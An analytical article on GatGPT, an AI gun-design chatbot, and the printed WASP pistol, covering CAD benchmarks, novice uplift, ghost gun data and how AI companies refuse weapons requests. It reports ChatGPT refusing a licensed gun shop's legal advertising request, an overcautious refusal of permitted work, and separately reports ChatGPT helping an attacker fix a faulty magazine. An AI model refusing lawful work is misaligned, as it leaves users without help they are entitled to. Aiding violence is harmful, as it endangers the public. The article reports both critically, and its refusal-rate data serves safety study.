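According to iXBT, the employee asked GatGPT to rework an existing single-shot pistol and wanted the new gun to be fully functional and look original. Life.ru says the model helped work out details after a person had agreed to the project. Aaj Tak says humans contributed technical checking, but does not explain who checked what.

So people chose the type of gun, supplied a design to start from, decided the proposal was worth making, and made it. GatGPT contributed at least the proposal. It is unclear whether the "plan" the team approved was already a finished design file. If it was only a description or a picture, somebody still had to turn it into an exact shape, which is most of what a CAD designer does.

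Wilson stresses that the WASP existed as a digital model before anyone made it, but that is true of almost every printed object and doesn't show who built the digital model. According to Newmoney.gr, he also insists that the gun is entirely the AI's work. The site remarks that this separates him from the finished weapon, even though his team's instructions led to it. He also has a commercial reason to make the claim, since he is promoting the AI model and not the pistol.

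Tom's Hardware calls the WASP "vibe-coded", slang for software that someone makes by telling an AI what they want instead of writing the code themselves. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but giving an AI a working program and asking for a different look shows little about whether the AI could have written the original.

### What "AI-designed" could mean

A company could call a desk lamp AI-designed whether the AI did a little of the work or a lot. The model might have restyled an existing lamp, changing its outer shape but not its joints or base. It might have adapted the lamp, for example by lengthening the arm and then making the base heavier so the lamp doesn't tip over. Or it might have done original engineering, by inventing a new joint and working out that it would hold.

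The evidence best supports restyling as the AI's contribution to the WASP. The employee asked for an original appearance, and the gun has one. The features that observers single out, such as the grip, are mostly external. But the pistol closely resembles the Liberator, so its novelty may be superficial.

The inside of the gun was plausibly adapted as well, because changing the outside of an object often requires changing something inside so that the parts still fit. The coverage does not make clear whether somebody at Defense Distributed made such changes or accepted GatGPT's.

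There is no public evidence that GatGPT did any original engineering. Nobody has pointed to a working feature of the WASP that the earlier pistol lacked. Even if someone did, GatGPT might have taken the feature from another designer's file in DEFCAD. An outside engineer could probably settle most of this quickly by comparing the two designs and reading the employee's conversation with GatGPT, but none of the coverage reports that anyone has done so.

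"AI-assisted" fits everything in the published accounts of the gun. "AI-designed" may also prove accurate, but so far the only evidence for it is Wilson's own claim. Wilson told reporters the gun was "AI-made", which is wrong if taken literally, because people made it.

### Three attempts to fire

The pistol misfired on the first attempt. Wilson checked it and tried again, and the second attempt put a hole in a cardboard target. The pistol also fired on the third attempt, but Life.ru reports that the bullet went above the target.

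The pistol fired in two of three attempts, a rate of 67%, but three attempts are too few to estimate its long-run success rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of long-run rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from about 9% to 99%.

If the pistol fires with probability p each time, the chance of at least two successes in three attempts is 3p² − 2p³. That chance falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.094, which is the lower end of the range. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − p³, which falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.992, the upper end. The demonstration is therefore compatible with a pistol that fails about nine times in ten and with one that almost never fails.

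Even this wide range assumes that the three attempts were independent and made under the same conditions. Wilson checked the pistol after the misfire, and if he corrected something, the later shots tested a slightly different gun. The cartridge may also have caused the misfire. All three attempts used one pistol, and another made from the same file might behave differently. A test this short can't show how long the gun lasts or how safe it is for the person holding it.

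The demonstration also didn't compare the gun with the existing pistol GatGPT started from. If that pistol already fired reliably, the two successful shots may be due more to its designer than to the AI. GatGPT's changes could even have made it worse. Finding out would require testing both guns many times, and the coverage mentions no such test.

### What two firearms experts thought

The Verge asked two specialists about the WASP, and neither admired it. Ashley Hlebinsky, a firearms historian who founded a consultancy called The Gun Code, cautioned that she couldn't reach firm conclusions without examining the pistol in person. But she said the AI seemed to have started a trigger guard, the loop that surrounds a trigger, and left it unfinished for no apparent reason. It reminded her of an AI-generated picture of a gun that is nearly right but has a few strange, unfinished places. She compared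 the pistol's overall look to the ray gun of the cartoon character Marvin the Martian. Hawking adds that the grip appears to be upside down.

Jonathan Ferguson, who looks after firearms and artillery at the Royal Armouries museum in Leeds, was harsher. He said the WASP was not a good firearm in technical terms, looked uncomfortable to hold and hard to aim, and, judging by the test, seemed only marginally functional. He said he would have expected clearly better from generative AI in 2026.

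Hlebinsky's observation is the best hint that a machine contributed to the shape, since a human designer would be unlikely to begin a guard and forget to finish it. It isn't proof, because the team saw and approved the proposal, and people who wanted to show off an AI's gun had little reason to remove the parts that looked most like an AI's mistakes. They had also asked for something original, so we can infer less about GatGPT's ability from the odd shape than if the employee had asked for the best pistol possible.

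Whether Ferguson was right to expect more depends on how well AI can design things in general. Researchers have tested AI's design ability on ordinary objects far more thoroughly than anyone has tested GatGPT.

### How text-to-CAD works

Some text-to-CAD systems predict a shape directly, as a cloud of points or a mesh of small flat faces. The result can look convincing, but it has no exact dimensions for an engineer to edit. Other systems produce a list of drawing commands, typically an outline followed by an instruction to stretch it into a solid. DeepCAD, an early system of this kind, was trained on 178,000 CAD models.

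Most recent systems use a language model to write a computer program that builds the shape. These programs usually use CadQuery, a Python tool for describing solid objects. *Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes two influential examples. Text-to-CadQuery trained language models further on 170,000 pairs of descriptions and programs, and found that larger models did better. CAD-Coder added step-by-step reasoning and a training reward for accurate geometry.

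Language models are well suited to writing programs because they have already learned from a great deal of Python. When Wang and colleagues made DeepSeek-V3.2 use drawing commands instead, it failed to produce 67% of simple shapes, up from 13%.

Suppose someone asks such a system for a bracket to hold up a shelf, without giving the depth of the shelf, the weight on it or the size of the screws. According to *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026), most systems treat the request as complete and try to repair the result when something goes wrong. The paper proposes finding and filling the gaps before the model writes any code. In this case, the user might add that each bracket must carry 10 kilograms, centred 10 centimetres from the wall.

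The model then writes a program that describes a plate against the wall, a plate under the shelf, a diagonal brace between them and some screw holes. CAD software runs the program. If the program stops with an error, many systems send the error message back to the model so it can try again. If it finishes, the software can check that the shape is a valid solid, meaning that its surface is closed and doesn't pass through itself.

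A bracket can pass that check and still be useless, because the check doesn't involve the screws, the wall or the shelf. The holes may be too small for the screws, and the printer may add small errors. Somebody has to measure the bracket or try it on the wall to know whether it fits.

The bracket's strength has to be tested separately. A 10-kilogram load pulls down with a force of about 98 newtons. If the top screw does all the holding and sits 10 centimetres above the bracket's lower edge, where the bracket presses against the wall, the screw must resist a pull of about 98 newtons. If the model had drawn a shorter bracket, with the screw only 5 centimetres above that edge, the shape would be just as valid a solid, but the pull would double to about 196 newtons. A simulation can estimate whether either version will bend or crack, and hanging weights on a printed bracket can show whether the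 simulation was right.

Finally, the bracket has to work in practice. Even if it is strong and its holes are perfect, nobody can put it up if the diagonal brace blocks the screwdriver.

### How well current models do with ordinary objects

Wang and colleagues mainly tested whether the programs ran and produced the right shape. They used 600 examples that people had prepared and checked, and gave the models up to three retries when a program failed. They measured accuracy partly by overlap, which is the volume shared by the model's shape and the correct one, divided by the total volume the two cover. Scores range from 0 for shapes that don't overlap to 1 for identical shapes.

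The table gives some of their results for requests that described what the object looked like. Each cell shows the share of requests that produced no valid shape, then the average overlap for the rest.

| Model | Basic shapes | Standard features | Advanced shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11% / 0.59 | 20% / 0.50 | 68% / 0.23 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 20% / 0.54 | 44% / 0.48 | 70% / 0.25 |
| Gemini3-Flash | 18% / 0.44 | 13% / 0.35 | 13% / 0.20 |
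| Text2CAD (specialised) | 11% / 0.08 | 6% / 0.04 | 2% / 0.04 |
| Text-to-CadQuery (specialised) | 44% / 0.07 | 67% / 0.04 | 80% / 0.02 |

Text2CAD almost always produced a valid solid, but it was almost always the wrong one. A ranking based only on valid shapes would have put it first for advanced work. Accuracy scores can also be misleading. The researchers rescaled every object to the same size before calculating one of their other measures, so a bracket at half the intended size could have scored perfectly.

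The general models in that comparison are now well behind the best available, and the harder tests of autumn 2026 use newer ones. In *LMBuild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 200 objects ranging from toys and furniture to complete machines. Given only an object's name and a picture of it, each system had to choose or create the parts, put them together, and specify the joints, materials and order of assembly.

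On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-6 Astra scored 96 for keeping parts from colliding, 75 for matching the picture, 45 for including all the parts the object needed to do its job, 42 for joints and movement, and 19 for whether the object could be operated in a simulation. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score for operation, at 22. The leading models are therefore much better at making an object that looks right and holds together than at making one that works.

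AI models do better when the request states exactly what the object has to do. When Liu and colleagues added explicit functional requirements to the requests, the average score for operation rose by 12 points. This may partly explain the stronger results in *Can It Actually Work?* (2026), a test of mechanisms with specified functions. Four leading models had one attempt at each of 46 tasks, with up to three hours of working time, and between them they solved 34. No single model solved that many, and the strongest, Fable 5.1, solved only 5 of the 15 most complex tasks. All four had the most trouble where parts had to engage, release or rub against each other.

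Working from an existing design is also difficult for AI models. *BenchCAD* (2026), a collection of 17,900 programs for parts from 106 industrial families, includes tests in which a model has to edit a part according to instructions. It lists faithful editing and recognising small details among the weaknesses of current models.

*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026), a case study of GPT-6 Astra, gives a fuller picture of how a leading model designs objects. Given an object's purpose, GPT-6 Astra did work that went well beyond restyling: it chose the dimensions, planned the order of construction, calculated loads and movements, and revised the design when its calculations showed a problem. But in complex assemblies, some parts had surfaces that crossed or failed to close, and GPT-6 Astra could not reliably find and correct these faults. The study concludes that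 a substantial gap remains between GPT-6 Astra's output and a CAD model fit for engineering use.

All these tests take place on a computer. For printed objects under real loads, Barber, Henry and Haile (2026), in *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints*, offer a small but useful experiment from the US Army's research laboratory. Their system, TIDES, doesn't use a language model to write code. It starts with a solid block and repeatedly adjusts where the material goes, trying to minimise

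L = c + β₁m − β₂v

In this formula, c measures how much the structure deforms under the load, m is how far the amount of material is from its target, and v is how closely the design resembles the text request, as scored by an AI model that matches pictures to words. The two β values set the weights of m and v.

The team asked for a beam with a large arch and another with a honeycomb pattern. They printed three copies of each, and three of a plain beam that the system had optimised for stiffness alone. They then loaded the beams in a testing machine. All the designs resisted the load, but the honeycomb beam bent about 13% more than the plain one, and the arch about 19% more. The simulation also predicted that the plain beam would bend least, but unlike the test, it seems to have ranked the arch ahead of the honeycomb. Barber and colleagues suggest that printing flaws may explain the difference.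 A simulation can therefore be broadly right and still rank two similar designs in the wrong order, even for a simple beam.

None of these studies included a firearm, so they don't provide a success rate for GatGPT. But they make Wilson's story more believable than it would have been in 2023, when the OECD recorded GatGPT as a chatbot. The best models are well able to propose a modified version of an existing object for people to check and build. Ferguson's expectation also looks reasonable for appearance, because leading models now score well on that measure.

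The WASP's strengths are roughly the opposite of those models' strengths. Its outside looks unfinished, but it fired twice. The working parts of the design may have come largely from the older pistol, with GatGPT mostly changing what surrounds them. Or GatGPT may be a weaker model that had a lot of help from the staff. One gun, made in response to a request for an unusual look, isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

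### Will the designs get better?

Wilson expects a larger library and more users to improve GatGPT's designs. According to The Verge, as quoted by Hawking, he predicts that a "constant back-and-forth" between users and the AI could "dramatically speed up" the arrival of new printed guns. He says only that this will happen "eventually", so the prediction would be hard to disprove.

The designs may well improve, as he says, but for a reason other than the two he gives. General AI models are getting better quickly, and if GatGPT runs on somebody else's model, Defense Distributed could switch to a stronger one without adding any files to the library. Progress in design has been uneven, though. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 for getting an object's functional shape right, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49. Both models scored 19 for whether the object could be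 operated.

The comparison by Wang and colleagues shows that a large collection of designs can't make up for a weak model, which weakens the case for more files. The specialised CAD systems were far less accurate than general models with no extra CAD training. The comparison is a little unfair to specialisation, because the specialised systems were smaller and had learned mostly from simple parts. A strong general model with good extra training might beat both.

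The contents of the collection matter as well. A design file records a shape, but it may not record whether the object worked, why the designer chose one thickness over another, or which earlier versions broke. With a thousand more such files, GatGPT would learn much more about what people have drawn than about what makes a design succeed.

A library can help more modestly, by supplying parts that a model would otherwise have to invent. Liu and colleagues found that this helped weaker models a great deal. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, averaged 62 for soundness and design when it could only pick parts from a catalogue, and 34 when it had to create them all. The strongest models did as well or better without the catalogue, which sometimes held them back. So DEFCAD's growth might help GatGPT most if GatGPT is not very good, and it would then help GatGPT select and copy existing work more than design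 something new.

Whether the prediction about users holds depends on what they contribute. Liu and colleagues let models revise their objects over three rounds, giving them pictures of the result from six sides and an automatic report of faults such as collisions and loose parts. Overall scores rose by only about 2%. Stating the functional requirements in the request helped much more. Wilson should therefore expect small gains from users who only point out faults, as the automatic report did. He could expect larger gains from users who explain precisely what the object has to do, but they would need to understand the object already.

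When a user corrects one of GatGPT's mistakes, that user's design improves, but later users benefit only if Defense Distributed keeps the conversation and uses it to train or guide the model. The coverage does not mention whether it does. Access is still limited to a small group, so there can't be many conversations to learn from.

Wilson's best argument is that the Liberator was also crude, and anyone who judged printed guns by it in 2013 would have badly underestimated what came later. The hobby's designers and reviewers made that progress, and GatGPT could become part of the same process. Wilson says that the WASP is the AI's work alone, but he also says that future guns will get better because people will argue with the AI. The more those arguments improve the guns, the less of the design will be the AI's, which would make credit harder to assign.

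## Whether the tool puts guns within reach of more people

GatGPT's designs could get much better without helping anyone make a gun who couldn't already. Uplift is how much more people achieve with a tool than with what they already had. A chatbot that helps a beginner make a working gun gives no uplift if the beginner would have managed just as well with a video, but even a poor chatbot may give a lot if the beginner would otherwise have given up.

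GatGPT can design a new gun, and it can advise someone who is building a gun from an existing design. Either function could help more people make guns. Wilson's publicity is mostly about designing, but the advice may matter more for beginners.

### What designing and advising could each add

People who want to print a gun already have designs to choose from. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in *Ghost Gun Crackdown*, a press release about the state's lawsuit against Holladay's group, that the defendants offer design files, step-by-step instructions and guides, and that they run a platform where designers test their work and submit it for approval. A new design from GatGPT lacks the record of problems that a design gains when other people try it, so a beginner who picked it over an established design might do worse.

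A new design makes more difference when the lack of a suitable design is what stops someone from making a gun. Someone abroad, for example, might find that every available design requires parts sold only in the United States. GatGPT might also let a skilled designer try more ideas in a month. That would help the designer first, and it would help beginners only if the designer published something better than what they could already get.

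Advice could help people for whom a finished file isn't enough. Holladay, who reviews gun designs and makes tutorials, supervised the Reason reporter who built a handgun in an afternoon. The pistol still developed a fault, which Holladay said a little more work would fix. The magazine concluded that its readers could do the same, but most of them wouldn't have his help. The experiment shows that a novice can succeed with a tested design and an expert teacher, but not how often novices succeed alone. A good AI adviser would have to provide roughly the help that Holladay gave.

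Tom's Hardware suggests that a model like GatGPT could fill that gap, but advice from people has already filled part of it. TRT World's *Untraceable 3D-printed weapons may soon surpass 'ghost guns' on US streets* describes a suspect in New York who said he came across a tutorial on printing a gun while watching a demonstration of the video game Call of Duty. The Manhattan district attorney's office asked YouTube to remove the tutorial.

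One clear advantage of a chatbot over a video is that it can respond to the particular thing that went wrong. ChatGPT offered the Tumbler Ridge attacker that kind of help with her faulty magazine. But the advantage depends on the answers being right, because bad advice wastes a beginner's time and, with a gun, could injure them.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The number of homemade guns depends on how many people try to make one and how often they succeed. If each successful person makes one gun, then

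guns made = people who try × chance of success

All the numbers in this table are invented, to show how the two factors interact.

| Invented scenario | People who try | Chance of success | Guns made |
|---|---|---|---|
| No GatGPT | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| GatGPT designs new guns that are no easier to make | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| GatGPT advises the same people | 1,000 | 22% | 220 |
| GatGPT advises them and attracts 1,000 more beginners | 2,000 | 16% | 320 |

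In the third scenario, advice barely improves the chance of success and adds 20 guns. In the fourth, the original 1,000 people still succeed 22% of the time and make 220 guns. The newcomers are less able or less committed, so only 10% of them succeed, but they make another 100 guns. People make 60% more guns than they did without GatGPT even though the average success rate is lower, so someone who looked only at that rate would wrongly conclude that the tool had made things safer.

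The tool could also attract people who would never have searched a library for a gun but might enjoy designing their own. If so, the second scenario would need a larger number in its first column.

The chance of success also can't exceed 100%. If beginners had a 20% chance, perfect advice could multiply the number of guns they made by five at most. If existing tutorials already gave them an 80% chance, perfect advice could increase that number by only a quarter. So the better the human guides are, the more GatGPT's effect depends on whether it persuades new people to try.

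Critics of GatGPT care more about who gets the guns than about how many there are. Suppose that, of the 120 extra guns in the last scenario, 100 belong to hobbyists who can legally own them. Another 12 belong to people who are legally barred from owning guns but would otherwise have bought stolen ones. The remaining 8 belong to barred people who would otherwise have had no gun. Those 8 are the uplift at issue in the argument about background checks. The 12 still matter to the police, who might have traced a stolen gun to its first buyer.

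One maker may also supply several people. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that regulates the gun trade, studied 316 of its trafficking investigations that involved homemade guns. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* reports that 183 of the 390 traffickers whose role was known made the guns themselves. About a third of those whose background was known had felony convictions. If one such person got good advice from the tool, they could arm customers who have never used a 3D printer.

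ATF also describes a November 2021 search of the basement of a Wisconsin man with a felony conviction. Agents found several 3D printers, gun design files and a finished printed .22 pistol, which ATF examiners found to work. He had the pistol almost five years before Wilson showed the WASP and two years before GatGPT first appeared as a chatbot.

### What the police recover

ATF publishes the best national figures on ghost guns, based on the guns that police recover and ask it to trace. The count rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023, and totaled 92,702 over the seven years. Ghost guns made up about 5% of the 515,121 trace requests ATF received for guns of all kinds in 2023, up from 0.5% in 2017.

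Most of the early ghost guns in these figures were pistols built from kits. The kits made an existing type of gun easier to build but did little for anyone who wanted a new design. The number of ghost guns that police found rose more than sixteenfold in five years. That rise is the best historical evidence that convenience alone can attract many new makers, although ATF attributes part of it to police getting better at recognising and reporting the guns.

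The kits attracted some people whom a dealer would have turned away. The Trace (2025), a news site that covers gun violence, reports that children bought kits and accidentally shot themselves. According to ATF, among ghost guns found with a person whose age was known, the share found with someone under 18 rose from 3.8% in 2017–2021 to 6% in 2022–2023.

Growth slowed to less than 1% in 2023, the first full year after ATF began to require background checks and serial numbers for most kits. But ATF's count also includes conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically but can't fire anything themselves. Recoveries of these devices almost doubled that year, from 2,924 to 5,816. Without them, the count fell by about 11%, from 24,308 to 21,674. The true fall may have been smaller, because another ATF table lists fewer devices for the same two years.

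Local figures are more recent. *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) reports that New York City police seized 10 ghost guns in 2020 and 293 in 2025. They had seized 199 in 2026 by 10 August, up from 168 at the same point in 2025 but well below the 304 of 2024. That was about 6% of all the guns they seized. Massachusetts police seized 196 ghost guns in 2025, or about 8% of the crime guns they took, according to a state count given in *Mass. police seized nearly 200 ghost guns in 2025* (Wade).

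None of these totals shows how many of the guns were 3D-printed. ATF's report has no national count of them, and the agency didn't update its tracing system to make them easier to report until August 2024. The most widely quoted figure comes from Everytown, which collected numbers from police departments. Michigan Public (2025) reports that 20 cities with five years of data recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. Everytown calls this an increase of nearly 1,000%, though the exact figure is about 916%, from a very low starting number.

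Nick Suplina, then Everytown's senior vice president for law and policy, told reporters that recoveries of printed guns were "doubling or tripling year over year" and that the pattern reminded him of ghost-gun kits. Average growth was slightly slower, at about 79% a year, but his comparison with kits holds up well. Recoveries of printed guns grew about tenfold in four years, and ATF's count of all ghost guns grew about twelvefold between 2017 and 2021. It is harder to predict whether printed guns will reach similar numbers, because anyone with the money could buy a kit, while printing takes a machine and some patience.

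The two categories can also move in opposite directions. New York police told Kriegstein that they were still finding more printed guns, even though ghost guns as a whole were below their peak. Anyone who switched from buying kits to printing guns already had access to a gun.

Recovery counts miss a good deal:

- They leave out guns that police never find, which probably includes most of those that hobbyists keep at home.
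- ATF's count also leaves out guns that local police find but don't submit for tracing, and ATF thinks there are many of these.
- A recovered gun was not necessarily used to hurt anyone. The crime analyst Asher (2026), in *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story*, notes that police trace many guns simply because they found them or were investigating them.

According to Asher, nearly 10% of all traced guns are linked to a violent crime. For ghost guns, ATF lists 1,692 traces linked to homicides or attempted homicides and 4,106 linked to other violent crimes, together about 6% of ghost gun traces. The two analyses may define violent crime differently, so the gap doesn't establish that ghost guns are less likely to be used in violence. Still, treating each recovered ghost gun as a shooting is misleading, because few of the traces are linked to violent crime.

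The most serious gap in these counts for judging GatGPT is that they all omit how the maker got the design or learned to build the gun. If police found twice as many printed guns in 2027, no one could tell from these counts whether the cause was GatGPT, better printers or another popular video.

### The killing of Brian Thompson

The best-known case involving a printed gun is the fatal shooting of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan in December 2024. Police arrested Luigi Mangione five days later and said he was carrying a partly 3D-printed pistol. Mangione is accused of the murder and has pleaded not guilty. He was still awaiting trial in New York in August 2026.

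If the police are right about the weapon, printed guns were already good enough for a killer to use almost two years before the WASP. That weakens the idea that people needed an AI to design a usable one. It doesn't show that printing made the killer more capable, because he might have been able to get another gun. Soon after the killing, The Trace looked at 12 online sellers known for offering gun kits and found at least four still selling them, so printing was not the only way to get an untraceable gun.

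### A novice, four chatbots and a drone

The closest thing to a test of AI advice on building a weapon involved a drone. Matt Smith, a freelance reporter with no engineering background, spent 11 months trying to build a self-guided attack drone with help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The drone was to carry chalk instead of explosives. He described the attempt in *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (2026), which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published as part of a joint project with Mother Jones.

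The chatbots were much better at software than at hardware. Smith got working code for the drone's onboard computer in a day, but spent months assembling the machine. The chatbots couldn't see his workbench, and they were bad at guessing that he had put one wire out of a dozen in the wrong place. He hired freelance experts in Africa and South Asia, and then a local expert to interpret their advice. In late July 2026, after several crashes, the drone followed a planned route by itself and then crashed again.

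Mother Jones presents the project as a sign of how close AI is to letting anyone build such a weapon. Smith's own account is more cautious about current chatbots, though he expects them to succeed within a few years. One failed attempt is too few to estimate a success rate. Smith also paid people to help, and nobody tried to build the same drone without chatbots, so it is unclear how much of his progress was due to AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that made a well-known film warning about killer drones, funded the work. That is a reason to treat the framing with some care, although a funder hoping for an alarming result would presumably have wanted the drone to land.

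The project is more informative about who tries. Smith began because he suspected that AI had made the job relatively easy, and he kept going when it turned out to be hard. As a reporter making a documentary, he had a budget and unusual reasons to persist. Still, his case shows that a tool's reputation can draw someone into a difficult project before there is proof that the tool can help.

Of GatGPT's two functions, designing a gun on a computer is closer to the software work that the chatbots did well, while advising someone who is building a gun is closer to the physical work, where Smith needed people. AI may therefore be worst at giving the advice that could help beginners most. However, far more can go wrong with a drone than with a simple printed pistol, and GatGPT's training on guns might make it a better adviser on guns than a general chatbot is on drones.

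### What a proper comparison would measure

A fair test would give similar beginners the same task and the same amount of time, and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would have what beginners have now, including existing designs, tutorials and whatever ordinary chatbots will answer. The second would also have GatGPT as an adviser. The third would have to use a design GatGPT had made for them, with only the ordinary sources of advice. Comparing the second group with the first would show how much GatGPT's advice helped, and comparing the third with the first would show whether a GatGPT design was any easier to build than an existing one.

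The researchers would count how many people finished, gave up, or made a dangerous mistake, and measure how long they took. Having dozens of beginners build guns would be hard to justify, so a trial would probably use a harmless printed mechanism of similar difficulty. That would be less informative, because GatGPT's main claimed advantage over other models is its training on guns.

Such a trial would also need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the success rate from p₀ to p₁, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

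n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

people. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about 290 people in each group. Detecting the rise from 20% to 22% in the invented example would take about 6,500, which is roughly as many people as DEFCAD has paying members. A trial of realistic size could therefore show that GatGPT helps beginners a great deal, but it could not rule out a small benefit.

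Even a perfect trial wouldn't show how many more people try to make a gun because of GatGPT, since the researchers decide how many take part. To find that out, someone would have to ask GatGPT's users whether they had tried to make a gun before, whether they would have tried without it, and whether they could have bought one legally. Defense Distributed is best placed to ask, since it chooses the users. GatGPT has few users at present, according to *Первый в мире пистолет, созданный ИИ, распечатали на 3D-принтере*, so it can't have drawn in many people directly, though publicity about it may have sent others to existing designs. The coverage of the WASP reports no survey of users or comparison of people working with and without GatGPT.

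## What mainstream AI companies refuse, and the limits of refusal

Defense Distributed admits few people to GatGPT, so most beginners who want a chatbot's help with a gun will ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have rules against using these products to build weapons, but the rules don't guarantee that the chatbots will refuse to help.

### How a company makes a model decline

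In a refusal, an AI model declines a request that its maker's rules forbid. These rules appear in a usage policy, which customers accept when they sign up. Customers who break the policy could lose their accounts. The policy doesn't affect the model directly, but the company's engineers use it as a standard when they build the model.

Training also accounts for many refusals. After a language model has learned from general text, its maker trains it further on sample requests with suitable replies, including refusals, and rewards it for replies that people or automated graders score highly. This makes a refusal the likely reply to a request for something like a pistol design, even in wording nobody anticipated, without the model looking up a rule. But the training is imprecise, so a model may refuse a harmless request that resembles a forbidden one, or answer a forbidden request that looks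 harmless.

Many companies add filters, separate programs that check the request before the model answers and the answer before the user sees it. Anthropic warns in its *Usage Policy* that its filters may block some outputs, and that a block doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule. Companies also watch for misuse across an account. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it revokes access when it detects someone trying to plan violence. A help page on Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated systems and human review.

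Even a good filter mostly stops innocent people if dangerous ones are rare. In an invented example, people ask a chatbot 100,000 questions about guns, and 100 come from people planning harm. A filter that blocks 90% of the dangerous questions and 2% of the others would stop 90 dangerous questions and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 96% of its blocks would be mistakes. A stricter filter that blocked 95% of the dangerous questions and 5% of the others would stop five more dangerous questions and 2,997 more harmless ones.

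### What the rules say about guns

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using the company's services for "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons". According to WSOC-TV, the prosecutors who wrote to AI companies in December complained that OpenAI's policies were vague and did not specifically mention firearms. The usage policies don't contain the word, but "conventional weapons" plainly includes guns, and OpenAI's separate shopping rules name firearms. The vaguer terms are "development" and "procurement", which OpenAI doesn't define. Read literally, the ban on procurement covers even legal purchases.

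Anthropic's rule is stricter about design. It forbids using Claude to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons", with no exception for hobbyists who can legally make a gun. It is looser about sales, forbidding only illegal sales and attempts to get around licensing or export controls. Anthropic adds that its policy does not exclude any industry as such. This version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. An earlier rule, quoted in *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, also forbade using Claude to "market, or distribute" weapons, which could have covered any gun shop's advertising.

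Google's general rules are the least explicit. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) doesn't mention guns. It forbids helping people break the law, such as by giving instructions for making or getting "illegal or regulated substances, goods, or services". Google allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* are more specific and list "guides for building weapons" among the things Gemini should not produce. The refusal Tom's Hardware got from Gemini went further and also ruled out explaining how printed guns operate. Google admits that Gemini will sometimes produce what the guidelines forbid.

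### The gun shop in Ohio

OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) prohibit listings for "firearms, ammunition, and firearm accessories". Williams linked these shopping rules to Everytown's recommendations and to the refusal at the Hesselings' gun shop. The policies are dated 29 September 2026, a day after the recommendations.

Nobody has shown a causal link, and OpenAI's documents are evidence against one. A preview copy of OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) dated 11 May, more than four months before Everytown's report, contains an identical line on firearms. The September version added dietary supplements, hazardous chemicals and in-game currency to the prohibited list but did not change the firearms line. The preview also predates the letter about chatbots and gun violence that the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee announced in June.

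The commerce policies also don't apply here, because they govern product listings and merchants in ChatGPT's shopping features, and Gennifer Hesseling wanted help writing a post for the shop's own social media. The refusal was more likely based on the general ban on weapons procurement, which was already in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). OpenAI revised those policies on 21 October 2026, but its summary of the changes lists children, national security and training other models, not guns.

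So the written rules on guns seem not to have changed that autumn. OpenAI may have changed the model or a filter, or ChatGPT may have been breaking the rule during the year it helped. The chatbot's explanations don't show which happened. It first told the interviewer for Williams's article that it couldn't promote even a legal gun sale, then later withdrew that answer as too broad. It had also readily recommended a suppressor to the columnist at Townhall, although helping a buyer choose one looks closer to procurement than helping a shop write an advertisement.

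ChatGPT still offered to help the Hesselings with general branding, event announcements, hiring posts and safety lessons, but it declined to write posts inviting customers to reserve a gun. Such posts bring in the shop's money, though they may be a small part of its work. Refusing to write them did little for public safety, because customers would still have faced a background check.

OpenAI may have reasons to accept that it will refuse some licensed dealers, since ChatGPT can't tell from a conversation whether a user really is one. Refusing a real dealer might cost OpenAI a subscription, but helping someone who falsely claims to be a dealer could be far more expensive. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company had helped facilitate a mass shooting, as Townhall notes.

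A company could reduce the problem by checking licences. Anthropic already invites people who work in cybersecurity and the life sciences to apply for less restrictive safeguards, and OpenAI grants some partners exceptions case by case. Neither policy mentions a similar scheme for gun dealers, although asking for a federal licence would be fairly easy. Alternatively, OpenAI could limit its ban to illegal sales, as Anthropic has, which would appear to allow the Hesselings' request.

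### How often models actually refuse

The most useful recent test covers help for terrorists, not gun design. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, published on 1 July 2026, gives results for almost 2,500 questions put to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The testers asked each question on its own and did not try again after a refusal. They requested the same information with a harmful purpose, an innocent purpose and no stated purpose.

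| What the testers measured | Rate |
|---|---|
| Full refusals, all questions | 57% |
| Replies that began with a refusal and then gave the content anyway | 15% |
| Replies with usable help beyond what a web search easily finds | about a third |
| Refusals of questions about explosives | about 80% |
| Refusals of questions about acquiring firearms | about a third |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
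| Compliance when the user stated an innocent purpose | 42% |
| Compliance by two models without their safety training | 89% and 100% |

Models refused questions about acquiring firearms far less often than questions about explosives. This may be partly because buying a gun is legal and ordinary in the United States, so developers have less reason to train models to refuse. A third of the questions included a harmful purpose, so a model that refused only those would have had a refusal rate of about a third, although the press release doesn't break down the firearms figure that way. It also gives no refusal rate for questions about designing or printing a gun. Developers may well have trained their models more thoroughly to refuse those, since their written rules single out making weapons.

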